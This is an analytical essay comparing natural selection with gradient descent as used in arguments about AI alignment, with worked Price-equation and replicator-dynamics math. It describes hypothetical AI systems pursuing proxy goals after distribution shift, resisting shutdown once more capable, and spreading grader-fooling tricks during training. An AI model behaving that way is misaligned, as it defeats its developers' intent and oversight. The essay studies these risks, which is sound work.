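# Natural selection and gradient descent: which features carry over in arguments about AI alignment

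## The two arguments from evolution and what they assume

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of the best-known arguments that this is hard draw on human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet the humans it produced want many other things. Human abilities later rose far faster than human genes could change. People who make these arguments expect something similar from gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks. Whether they are right depends on how alike the two processes are, and in which respects.

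### Natural selection

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population vary, that offspring partly inherit the traits that vary, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes the process as a repeating cycle, using the example of long-legged wolves that narrowly catch prey, which causes genes for long legs to multiply.

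Suppose that 10% of the wolves carry a variant for longer legs and raise 2.2 pups each, while the rest raise 2.0. The population average is then 2.02. The variant's relative fitness, meaning its reproductive success divided by that average, is about 1.09. If pups inherit the variant faithfully, its share in the next generation is 10% × 1.09, or 10.9%. Nobody planned for longer legs. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and the helpful ones spread over many generations because their carriers raise more surviving pups.

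Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the DNA it inherits, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop. Selection acts through the phenotype, but only the genotype passes to offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* stresses that the developed organism does not alter the genome it hands on. For example, if a wolf discovers a better way to hunt, its pups are not born knowing it.

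Genes can also spread when an organism helps relatives who carry copies of them. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Writers on AI often call it evolution's objective, as shorthand. Natural selection has no aims, and the "objective" is a summary of which variants tend to persist.

### Gradient descent and the stages of training

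A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine the output it gives for any input. Training begins with random parameters and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient records, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters together, each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

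new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

A network with two parameters, w and b, can illustrate a step of gradient descent. It outputs w·x + b, and both parameters start at 1. For the input x = 2, the network outputs 3, but the correct answer is 7. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 16, and the gradient is −16 for w and −8 for b. A step of size 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and b to 1.4, which raises the output to 5 and lowers the loss to 4. This single example determined which way both parameters moved, and how far relative to each other. Training a large network uses the same calculation with billions of parameters.

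Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in at least two stages. During text prediction, the model receives a passage of mostly human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the one that came next, so every position in the text has a right answer. During reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model writes whole responses or attempts whole tasks, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the only feedback is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt rather than for each step. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in both stages, but the score comes from a different source in each.

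Arguments from evolution often refer to "training" without distinguishing text prediction from reinforcement learning, which hides a disagreement. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist holds that training a model to predict text did produce a predictor of text. The pessimist replies that developers then immediately applied reinforcement learning. The optimist answers that reinforcement learning, as developers use it, only steers a model whose abilities come mostly from copying human thought, and often includes a penalty for drifting far from the original predictor. The optimist concedes that this answer is weaker where developers rely on reinforcement learning for the abilities themselves.

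### The inner-goals argument

The vocabulary of this argument comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it pursues no goal. A planning program does pursue one, in the sense that it searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training might produce a network that works this way. Its inner goal would be the objective its own search uses. Developers write the loss rather than this inner goal, which is whatever objective happened to give good results under that loss.

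Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze. Developers reward an agent for reaching a door, and during training every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals lead to different places. This change from training conditions to new ones is called a distribution shift. Redness was a proxy that coincided with success during training but not in the new maze.

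Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from outside machine learning. Plants rely on fixed responses tuned by selection, but humans plan, and they plan for food, company, status and sex, with little thought for how common their genes will be in the population. Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why selection would have produced proxies like these. One is that proxies require less thinking. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who feels pain has an immediate reason to avoid it. Another is that nothing early humans could see or hear revealed that genes existed, so a desire to spread them would have required an inborn concept of DNA. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a similar point, that no brain represented the idea of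 natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* retells a story from the book's fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One expects humans to care only about genetic fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other expects them to have a collection of drives that merely correlated with fitness. The second alien is right, since people who understand evolution still use contraception and enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

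AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) makes the step from evolution to AI most clearly. It argues that developers cannot insert a wish to help people, so they reward a sign of it, such as users expressing approval. A system with far more power than it had in training might find that drugging people produces more approval than helping them. Or it might have picked up a stranger preference, as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

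Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Over many generations, natural selection favoured heritable traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans did not end up with fitness as their inner goal. They ended up with proxies, such as a taste for sugar and sexual desire, that led to reproduction in ancestral conditions.
3. Conditions changed, the proxies came apart from reproduction, and people kept following the proxies.
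4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it changes a system according to how its behaviour scores, whichever inner goal lies behind the behaviour.
5. Powerful AI systems will face conditions, and have options, that were absent from their training.
6. Such systems will therefore probably pursue inner goals that come apart from what their developers trained for.

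Premises 2 and 3 are claims about humans, and critics dispute whether humans fail evolution's objective. Premise 4 relies on the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. The argument also assumes that AI systems will have inner goals, which Hubinger and colleagues treated as an open question.

Some versions of the argument reach a stronger conclusion than line 6. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical response to the book, paraphrases the book as claiming that you can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want in other circumstances. A mismatch does not establish that kind of unpredictability. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks aliens who watched early humans closely could have foreseen that the humans' civilized descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. If so, a careful observer could have predicted the mismatch in humans.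 A developer who can predict which proxies a training setup will produce can choose a different setup.

### The capability-jump argument

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) adds a claim about speed. Soares expects some AI system to begin working well far outside its training conditions, to the point of mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology without needing training in each field. Similarly, humans landed on the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn". A plainer name is a capability jump, a rise in ability much faster than any the outer training process produced before.

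The evidence is again the human case. The highest airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by any animal began to rise much faster once humans started to build machines. Soares says explicitly that the argument does not depend on an AI rewriting its own code, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. In a critic's restatement of the argument, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a slow outer process built a fast inner one, whose gains soon far exceeded everything the outer process had put in.

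The premises are these:

1. Natural selection raised the abilities of human ancestors slowly, through changes in their genes.
2. It eventually produced brains that could gain new abilities with no further genetic change.
3. Those gains came far faster than selection could produce them, or correct their effects.
4. Gradient descent, too, may produce a system with its own, faster way of gaining ability.
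5. AI ability may therefore rise abruptly, at a pace that training does not set.
6. Skill at reasoning carries over to new conditions better than the goals and restraints that developers trained in.
7. Good behaviour before the jump is therefore a poor guide to behaviour after it.

Line 6 needs separate support, because a system's ability could in principle rise abruptly without its goals changing. Soares argues that many different tasks push a system towards the same habits of accurate thinking, since those habits share a simple logical structure, but that no comparable structure leads it towards the goals its developers prefer. A system that gets better at pursuing its goals will also have reasons to resist restraints such as being willing to shut down. A commenter on the post questioned the timing, suggesting that a system might become superhuman at science well before it pursues any goal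 coherently enough to resist restraints. Researchers would then have capable help while the restraints still held.

Soares mentions three replies to the human example but does not answer them: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and culture may have been the decisive invention. The post also discounts most reassuring evidence from existing models, on the grounds that one would expect good answers to moral questions before a jump in any case. A reader who accepts that discount has little left to go on except the theory of reasoning and the human precedent, so the argument depends heavily on the precedent.

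Either argument could be right without the other, but the most pessimistic forecasts depend on both. If a system's inner goals differ from what its developers intended but its ability rises gradually, the developers may have time to notice and retrain it. If its ability jumps but its goals stay as intended, the result is a very capable system that does what its developers wanted.

### Proof, estimate and illustration

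People appeal to evolution for three different purposes, and the same fact about humans can support one strongly and another only weakly.

As a proof of possibility, the human case shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, and one genuine instance is enough to show this. Hubinger and colleagues claim roughly this and no more. In a footnote, they call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The human case supports a conclusion about optimization processes in general. Showing that gradient descent can produce the same mismatch takes either an argument that the two processes are alike or a direct experiment, such as a real version of the red-door maze.

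Using evolution to estimate likelihood requires more assumptions. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* relies on human evolution as "our only example" of an outer process producing general intelligence, and Soares likewise calls it the one real example. A single example is evidence about the next case only if both belong to the same class. People define that class differently, and their choice nearly determines the estimate. The commenter who raised the question of timing also asked Soares whether raising a child counts as an example of intelligence being developed. If it does, there are billions of examples, and most turn out tolerably well.

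Illustration is the most modest of the three. The example of contraception makes the idea of a proxy easy to grasp, even for readers who think gradient descent works quite differently from natural selection. It gives those readers no reason to expect the same outcome in AI.

### A test for carrying conclusions over

Using human evolution as evidence about AI requires knowing why it turned out as it did. A conclusion drawn from natural selection applies to gradient descent only if gradient descent shares the feature that produced the outcome.

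Yudkowsky and Soares apply much the same test in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book. In their example, someone who had studied only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and a blood supply. Human arms have both mostly because of what evolution can easily build, and those reasons do not apply to metal and electric motors. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should expect human kindness to appear in an AI, because kindness, in their account, came from shortcuts that were open to natural selection in a particular line of social primates.

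The test applies to pessimistic conclusions as well as optimistic ones. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a companion supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, traces human friendship and honesty partly to the genome bottleneck. Whatever evolution selects must be encoded in a genome far smaller than the brain it builds, which favours simple solutions. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each parameter directly. But Hubinger and colleagues use the same bottleneck to help explain why humans lack fitness as a goal. Anyone who stops predicting kindness in AIs because the bottleneck is missing should also stop using it as a reason to expect proxies. Their other reasons don't depend on the bottleneck. These include the computation that thinking requires and the fact that goals producing the same behaviour earn the same reward.

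Failing the test removes a reason to believe a conclusion but doesn't show that it is false. For example, a robot arm may have a soft covering because it works next to people, and an AI may acquire bad proxies in a way that has no counterpart in biology. The test's result may also differ between text prediction and reinforcement learning, so each candidate feature needs checking against both.

| Feature of natural selection | What it may explain in humans | Argument that uses it |
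|---|---|---|
| Selection acts on behaviour and its results, whatever the inner goal | Proxies in place of fitness | Inner goals |
| Mutations arise without regard to whether they help | Slow genetic improvement | Capability jump |
| Feedback amounts to a count of surviving descendants | A loose link between drives and reproduction | Inner goals |
| Inherited information passes through a small genome | Simple drives, with much left to learn after birth | Both |
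| What an individual learns does not enter its genes | A long slow period before abilities took off | Capability jump |
| Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness | The absence of fitness from human motives | Inner goals |
| Nobody foresaw new conditions or corrected the result | Proxies that stayed in place after they stopped working | Both |

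## What the Price equation says about selection and about training

The inner-goals argument assumes that natural selection and gradient descent both change a system according to how well its behaviour scores. An equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, makes that assumption precise. It expresses the change in a trait's average between two generations as the sum of a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The behaviour of a neural network in training follows a very similar equation. The similarity is close enough to predict some side effects of training, but it leaves out much of what the inner-goals argument depends on.

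### Deriving the equation

Suppose a population contains several types of individual. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ. The trait can be anything measurable, such as height, or a score of 1 for having some feature and 0 for lacking it. The average trait value in the population is z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ is the sum over all types.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank defines q′ᵢ as the fraction of the new generation that descends from type i, and z′ᵢ as the average trait value of those descendants. A short-legged pup of long-legged parents therefore counts towards the long-legged type and lowers that type's z′. An individual whose parents are of different types counts partly towards each.

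The change in the average is

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now add and subtract Σ q′ᵢzᵢ, which is the average the new generation would have if offspring exactly matched their parents. Rearranging gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

In the left-hand sum, the types change their shares of the population but keep their trait values. In the right-hand sum, the shares stay at their new levels and the trait values change.

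Relative fitness, w, connects the old shares to the new ones, since q′ᵢ = wᵢqᵢ. Substituting this turns the left-hand sum into Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ. Because relative fitness always averages 1, that sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait. Covariance is positive when individuals with more of one quantity tend to have more of the other, and negative when they tend to have less. The right-hand sum is the population average, written E, of fitness times the change in the trait. Together they make the Price equation:

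Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term. The other part is the transmission term.

None of these steps involves genes. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank (2017) applies the equation to how people get to work. If people start taking the train only after learning about it from someone who already does, these recruits are the "descendants" of existing train travellers. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) observes that the split is the product rule of calculus applied to finite changes. Economists use the same split to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part associated with differences in education and a part associated with differences in pay for the same education.

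### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a population has a trait (scored 1) and 80% lacks it (scored 0). Individuals with the trait leave 1.5 offspring for every 1 that the others leave. Average fitness is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the relative fitness of individuals with the trait is 1.5 / 1.1, or 1.364. The selection term is 0.2 × (1.364 − 1) = 0.073. If offspring match their parents exactly, the trait goes from 20% to 27.3% of the population in one generation.

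Now suppose that individuals with the trait pass on only 90% of it. Their descendants average 0.9 instead of 1, so their Δz is −0.1 and the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.364 × (−0.1) = −0.027. The net change is 0.045. In the extreme case, parents pass on none of the trait, as with a hunting technique that a wolf taught itself.

| Share of the trait passed on | Selection term | Transmission term | Net change | New average |
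|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| 90% | 0.073 | −0.027 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| 0% | 0.073 | −0.273 | −0.200 | 0 |

The selection term is the same in every row. The terms are rounded separately. A skill can greatly help its owner reproduce and still be missing from every newborn in the next generation. Gradient descent on a single network doesn't lose what it has learned in this way, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

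The transmission term covers much more than poor inheritance. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller 2017) lists mutation, a changed environment and selection among entities inside the parent, such as competing cells. Applying the equation again to the change within each type gives a nested version for selection at several levels.

### From covariance to the Lande equation

The selection term can be rewritten so that it looks much more like a step of gradient descent. A covariance equals the slope of a regression line multiplied by a variance:

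Cov(w, z) = slope of w on z × Var(z)

In the example, relative fitness is 1.364 with the trait and 0.909 without it, so the slope is 0.455. The variance of a trait that 20% of individuals have is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their product is again 0.073. The change depends on both how much the trait helps (the slope) and how much the population differs in it (the variance). If only 1% of the population had the trait, the variance would be about 0.01 and a generation of selection would raise the trait's frequency by only half a percentage point, even though individuals with the trait would still leave 50% more offspring than everyone else.

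Biologists usually want to know how much of the change the next generation will keep, so they replace the trait with its breeding value, the portion that an individual passes on to its offspring. Queller shows that this moves the ordinary loss from imperfect inheritance into the covariance and leaves a transmission term that is often small enough to ignore. For a single trait, the result is the breeder's equation, which multiplies the selection among parents by the trait's heritability. If a farmer breeds only from animals that average 10 kg above the rest of the herd, and heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average about 4 kg heavier.

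With several traits at once, the same reasoning produces the Lande equation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is a list of trait averages, and β is a list of the rates at which relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits are held constant. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, with the variances on the diagonal. The equation assumes that the measured traits account for the whole relationship between genes and fitness, so it can be wrong if an unmeasured trait also affects survival.

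When individuals differ only slightly, a regression line fitted to their traits and fitness has almost the same slope as the fitness surface at that spot, and the slope of a surface is its gradient. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes the Lande equation as literally gradient ascent. In this equation, β is the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness, and G determines how far the population moves in each direction.

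### Traits that change without being selected

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, because some genes affect both. Fitness depends only on trait A, so β is (0.2, 0). The Lande equation gives

change in A = 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

change in B = 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

Trait B has no effect on fitness, but it changes half as much as trait A. Biologists call this a correlated response, and breeders who select animals for one trait often change other traits too.

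A correlated response can outweigh selection in the opposite direction. If trait B is slightly harmful, with β = (0.2, −0.05), trait A rises by 0.175 and trait B still rises by 0.05. Trait B stops rising only when the penalty on it reaches 0.1.

An observer who measured only trait B would find that its covariance with fitness was 0.1 and might conclude that the trait was useful. The single-trait Price equation gives the correct size of the change, but it cannot distinguish a trait that causes success from one that accompanies it. The Lande equation can, if the observer has measured both traits and the two sometimes occur apart. Frank's 2026 paper makes the same point more generally. Such decompositions only describe change until someone adds a causal assumption, such as a claim about what would happen if one gene changed and the rest stayed the same.

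### The same result for a neural network

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the parameters at a rate of −∇L, where L is the loss. Let z be any property of the network that depends smoothly on its parameters, such as its output for a particular input or the probability that it takes a particular action. By the chain rule, z changes at the rate

dz/dt = −∇z·∇L

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. Training raises z if the parameter changes that raise it outweigh those that lower it. As in the Price equation, z can be something that nobody set out to change.

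The two-parameter network that illustrated gradient descent earlier shows how this works. Its outputs lie on a straight line, and one step of training on input 2 moved the slope from 1 to 1.8 and the intercept from 1 to 1.4. The same step also affected inputs that were not in the training data:

| Input | Output before the step | Output after the step | Product of its gradient with that of input 2 |
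|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (trained) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

The output for input 3 rose by more than the output the step was correcting, and the output for input −1 fell. The output for input −0.5 did not change, because the effects of the two parameters cancelled exactly. All four outputs use the same two parameters, so sharing parameters does not guarantee that behaviours move together. They move together when the same parameter changes push them in the same direction.

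The products in the last column play the same role as G in the Lande equation. If many copies of the network each received small, independent random changes to the slope and the intercept, their outputs for inputs 2 and 3 would covary in proportion to 7, and their outputs for inputs 2 and −1 in proportion to −1. The behaviours of a single network in training are linked in the same way, even though there is no population.

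Researchers use this relationship to study language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, adopts a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. The formula multiplies the error on the training prompt, the gradient products for the two prompts (together called the "empirical neural tangent kernel"), and a factor for how the model turns raw scores into probabilities. It is harder to apply to whole responses because each word fragment becomes part of the input for the next. The paper therefore applies the formula only to the first fragment, citing earlier evidence that this fragment largely determines whether a model refuses.

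For a real network the formula is an approximation, accurate for one small step. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives it by treating the network as locally linear, and proves that the influence is symmetric between two examples. (In the small network above, the product for inputs 2 and 3 is 7 whichever of them is used for training.) The paper also shows that the kernel hardly changes if the network is very wide, the starting parameters are suitable and the steps are small. One calculation would then serve for the whole of training. Otherwise the links between behaviours can change as the network learns. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel stayed relatively stable in an experiment with handwritten digits, and Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of examples on one another stayed roughly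 stable when they fine-tuned language models. These results make short-range predictions about fine-tuning reasonable, but they are weaker grounds for predicting the end of a long training run from its beginning.

### One formula for many processes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection and the main training algorithms into a single formula:

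Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for average traits in natural selection and for the parameters in a network. The force f is the direction of improvement, and the metric M scales the movement in each direction. The bias b is systematic change from other sources, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero.

The derivation starts from the Price equation. Regressing fitness on traits turns the selection term into Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f is the vector of regression slopes. The transmission term becomes b, and Frank then adds ξ. As variation in the population shrinks towards zero, the regression slopes become gradients, and the formula describes a single set of parameters instead of a population average. M can no longer come from differences between individuals, so the algorithm has to supply it.

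Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, has a more complicated M than the plain method. It keeps a running average, v, of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of v. It also keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, which carries the parameters further in the direction they have been moving.

| Process | M | f | b | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
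| Natural selection | Covariances among traits in the population | Partial regressions of fitness on traits | Changes between parents and offspring | Chance |
| Plain gradient descent | The step size η, the same for every parameter | Gradient of performance (the loss with its sign reversed) | None | None |
| Gradient descent on random samples of data | η | Gradient of performance | None | Sampling error |
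| Adam | η / (√v + a small constant), set separately for each parameter | Gradient of performance | Momentum | Sampling error |

M affects an update's side effects on other inputs as well as its speed, even when the data and the loss are the same. In the small network, the gradient was twice as large for the slope as for the intercept, so plain gradient descent moved the slope twice as far. If recent gradients had matched the current one, Adam would have moved both parameters equally. Suppose it raised each by 0.6. The output for input −0.5 would then rise by 0.3, whereas plain gradient descent left it unchanged. The output for input −1 would stay the same, whereas plain gradient descent lowered it.

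The table also shows where evolution and training differ. Natural selection can only use variation that exists. If individuals don't differ in some direction, that entry of M is zero and the population cannot move that way, however large the benefit. Strong selection also uses up variation. Once 99% of a population has a trait, the variance has fallen to about 0.01, and Frank notes that mutation may take a long time to restore it. Plain gradient descent has neither limitation, because its M is a step size that the developer chooses.

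The force also differs, because fitness in the Price equation is relative to the rest of the population. In the worked example, holders of the trait begin with 1.364 times the average fitness. After one generation they are more common, which raises the average and lowers their relative fitness to 1.32. Sometimes an advantage disappears entirely. In Queller's example of a population with too many females, mothers who produce more sons do well until sons become common. A network that predicts text has a fixed target, because the next word in a passage does not depend on how other networks would have continued it. Training in which models compete with one another is closer to the biological case.

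Frank's 2026 paper extends the comparison to backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through its layers. In Frank's account, both processes trace success back to its sources, genes in one case and parameters in the other. This fairly describes the form of the two calculations, but they don't trace success equally well. Backpropagation computes f for every parameter from a single example, whereas a population's regression slopes emerge only through many births and deaths. The formula takes f as given, however it was obtained.

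### The limits of an identity

The Price equation is true by definition. Given any two populations and a record of who descends from whom, its two sides must be equal, so no observation could contradict it. Some biologists consider this a serious weakness. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Frank answers in the 2012 review, compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you must always score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, as he had called it in 1995, but replies that mathematicians often discover connections by rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form. Both sides can be right. The equation did reveal that selection and training share a form, but because that form holds for every possible outcome, sharing it does not make any particular outcome more likely.

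The Price equation also covers only one step. The 90% inheritance in the worked example could mean that every child of a holder has the trait at nine-tenths strength, or that one child in ten lacks it completely. The average is 0.245 either way. But if fitness rises in proportion to the strength of the trait, selection in the next generation adds 0.072 in the first case and 0.082 in the second, because the variances differ. Continuing the calculation requires a model of inheritance, which the Price equation does not contain. The network equation is limited in the same way, because each step changes the gradients that determine the next. Arguments about AI alignment concern the result of very many steps, followed by use in conditions that were never part of training.

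Grimmer also objects to Frank's law in particular, calling it a genuine unification but "taxonomic rather than generative". The law can sort an algorithm's parts into force, metric, bias and noise, but it does not identify a fitness landscape, a mode of reproduction or a pattern of mortality that would produce the algorithm. Grimmer finds this gap most obvious in the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the formula instead of deriving it from genetic drift, the random change that comes from sampling a finite population. The law also fits Adam easily, even though, by Grimmer's analysis, Adam's momentum has to be modified before it matches any faithful simulation of evolution.

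The objection is sound, and Frank largely concedes it when he describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change." The formula fits nearly any learning algorithm, so it cannot show that two of them will produce similar minds. Showing that selection can behave like gradient descent requires a specified mechanism and a proof, which Grimmer then offers for asexual populations.

### Goals that earn the same score

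The red-door maze shows what these equations do not determine. In a hypothetical population of agents, 15% seek doors, 5% seek red things and 80% wander at random. Every door in the maze is red, so both kinds of seeker reach it, and each seeker leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a wanderer. The trait "reaches the door" therefore belongs to 20% of the population and has a fitness of 1.5 against 1, as in the worked example, so the selection term is again 0.073.

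After one generation, door-seekers are 20.5% of the population and red-seekers 6.8%. Each group has grown by the same factor, so there are still three door-seekers for every red-seeker. Selection will eventually remove the wanderers, but it will not change that ratio as long as the doors stay red. The ratio depends on how common each goal was at the start and on whether mutation turns one goal into the other more easily than the reverse.

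Training likewise cannot distinguish between two networks that give identical outputs on every training input. The one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting parameters and on how those parameters link different behaviours.

This supports the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection in acting on scored behaviour. Both processes can strengthen a proxy that correlates with success, or even a trait that contributes nothing to it. But this doesn't support the claim that they will produce a desire for proxies rather than for the thing being scored. The Price equation would have held just as exactly if humans had evolved to want only copies of their genes. A trait such as "wants to leave descendants" is a z like any other, and it would have spread if it had varied, been heritable and covaried with fitness.

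To predict which goal emerges, we therefore need to know which variants were available, and on this point the human example transfers poorly to language models. A desire to spread genes was hardly among the variants available in early humans, for the reason Hubinger and colleagues gave. A language model, however, enters reinforcement learning after being trained to predict human writing, which discusses doors, redness and the aims of AI developers. The goal its developers intend may therefore be among the variants that training can strengthen, along with many proxies.

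## Replicator dynamics and proofs that selection can approximate gradient descent

Comparing natural selection and gradient descent more strictly than the Price equation allows requires a definite rule for each process. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection among competing types, is mathematically identical to one form of reinforcement learning and closely related to the form that developers commonly use. Several proofs also start from random mutation and selection and arrive at gradient descent. These proofs all rely on assumptions that don't hold in living populations, which matters more for some arguments about AI than for others.

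### The replicator equation as Bayesian updating

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i has share pᵢ and payoff rᵢ, and the average payoff is r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ. The replicator equation is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average, in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The equation is the selection term of the Price equation applied to a type's own share, in continuous time and with perfect inheritance. It doesn't include mutation, so a type that is absent stays absent.

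When time is counted in generations, a type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness. Bayes' rule for revising beliefs has the same form. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, and then observes something 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, should raise that chance to 27.3%. In the earlier example, a trait carried by 20% of a population reached the same figure after one generation in which its carriers had 1.5 times as many offspring as the others.

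On this reading, the starting shares are a prior, and each generation provides evidence. Two hypotheses that predict every observation equally well keep the same relative odds no matter how much evidence arrives. Similarly, the door-seekers and red-seekers kept their 3-to-1 ratio in the maze with red doors because they were equally fit there. The parallel is purely formal, since fitness measures reproduction, not truth.

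### How policy gradient differs

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each behaviour. A softmax policy gives each behaviour i a score sᵢ and chooses it with probability pᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ. Language models choose each word fragment this way.

Policy gradient moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward. Increasing sᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

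∂r̄/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The ordinary method therefore changes each score at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), whereas the replicator equation would require a rate of rᵢ − r̄. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies the extra factor pᵢ as the difference between the two rules.

Natural policy gradient removes the factor because it measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) shows that for a softmax policy this gives the replicator equation exactly. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) states that, in discrete steps, the method multiplies each action's old probability by e^(step size × expected future reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This update again has the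 form of Bayes' rule.

The additional factor arises because a model learns by trying behaviours. It rarely tries a rare behaviour, so it rarely updates that behaviour's score. Each update also has little effect on the probability, because the probability is small. Only this second effect applies to selection. A rare variant starts from a small base, but each carrier reproduces at the same higher rate however few carriers there are.

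Suppose there are only two behaviours, one with probability p and reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Under the replicator rule, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p), and under ordinary policy gradient it grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)². The table compares these rates, with the step size set to 1 in both.

| Starting probability | Growth, replicator | Growth, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, replicator | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient |
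|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.016 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 6.9 | 506 |

A larger step size would shorten the times in the last column but leave their proportions the same. If the behaviour is a hundred times rarer, the wait roughly triples under the replicator rule and becomes 76 times as long under the ordinary one.

This applies equally to behaviour that developers want and behaviour they don't. Reward alone will barely strengthen a good behaviour that the model almost never tries, which is a reason to demonstrate it first. A trick that fools the grader will also spread slowly if it starts out rare, but that delay doesn't prevent it from spreading later. Barzdukas and colleagues describe a proof that every behaviour with less than the highest available reward eventually fades towards zero. A behaviour can also take over abruptly.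 One that starts at 1% spends about 47 of its 54 time units below 10% and takes over in the last 7 or so.

The factor causes particular trouble when rewards change partway through training. Hennes and colleagues simulated a guessing game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails afterwards. By the switch, a policy-gradient player had almost stopped playing tails, so it relearned tails slowly. With a useless third option added, its losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while those of Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator rule, stayed roughly constant.

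### Behaviours that earn the same reward

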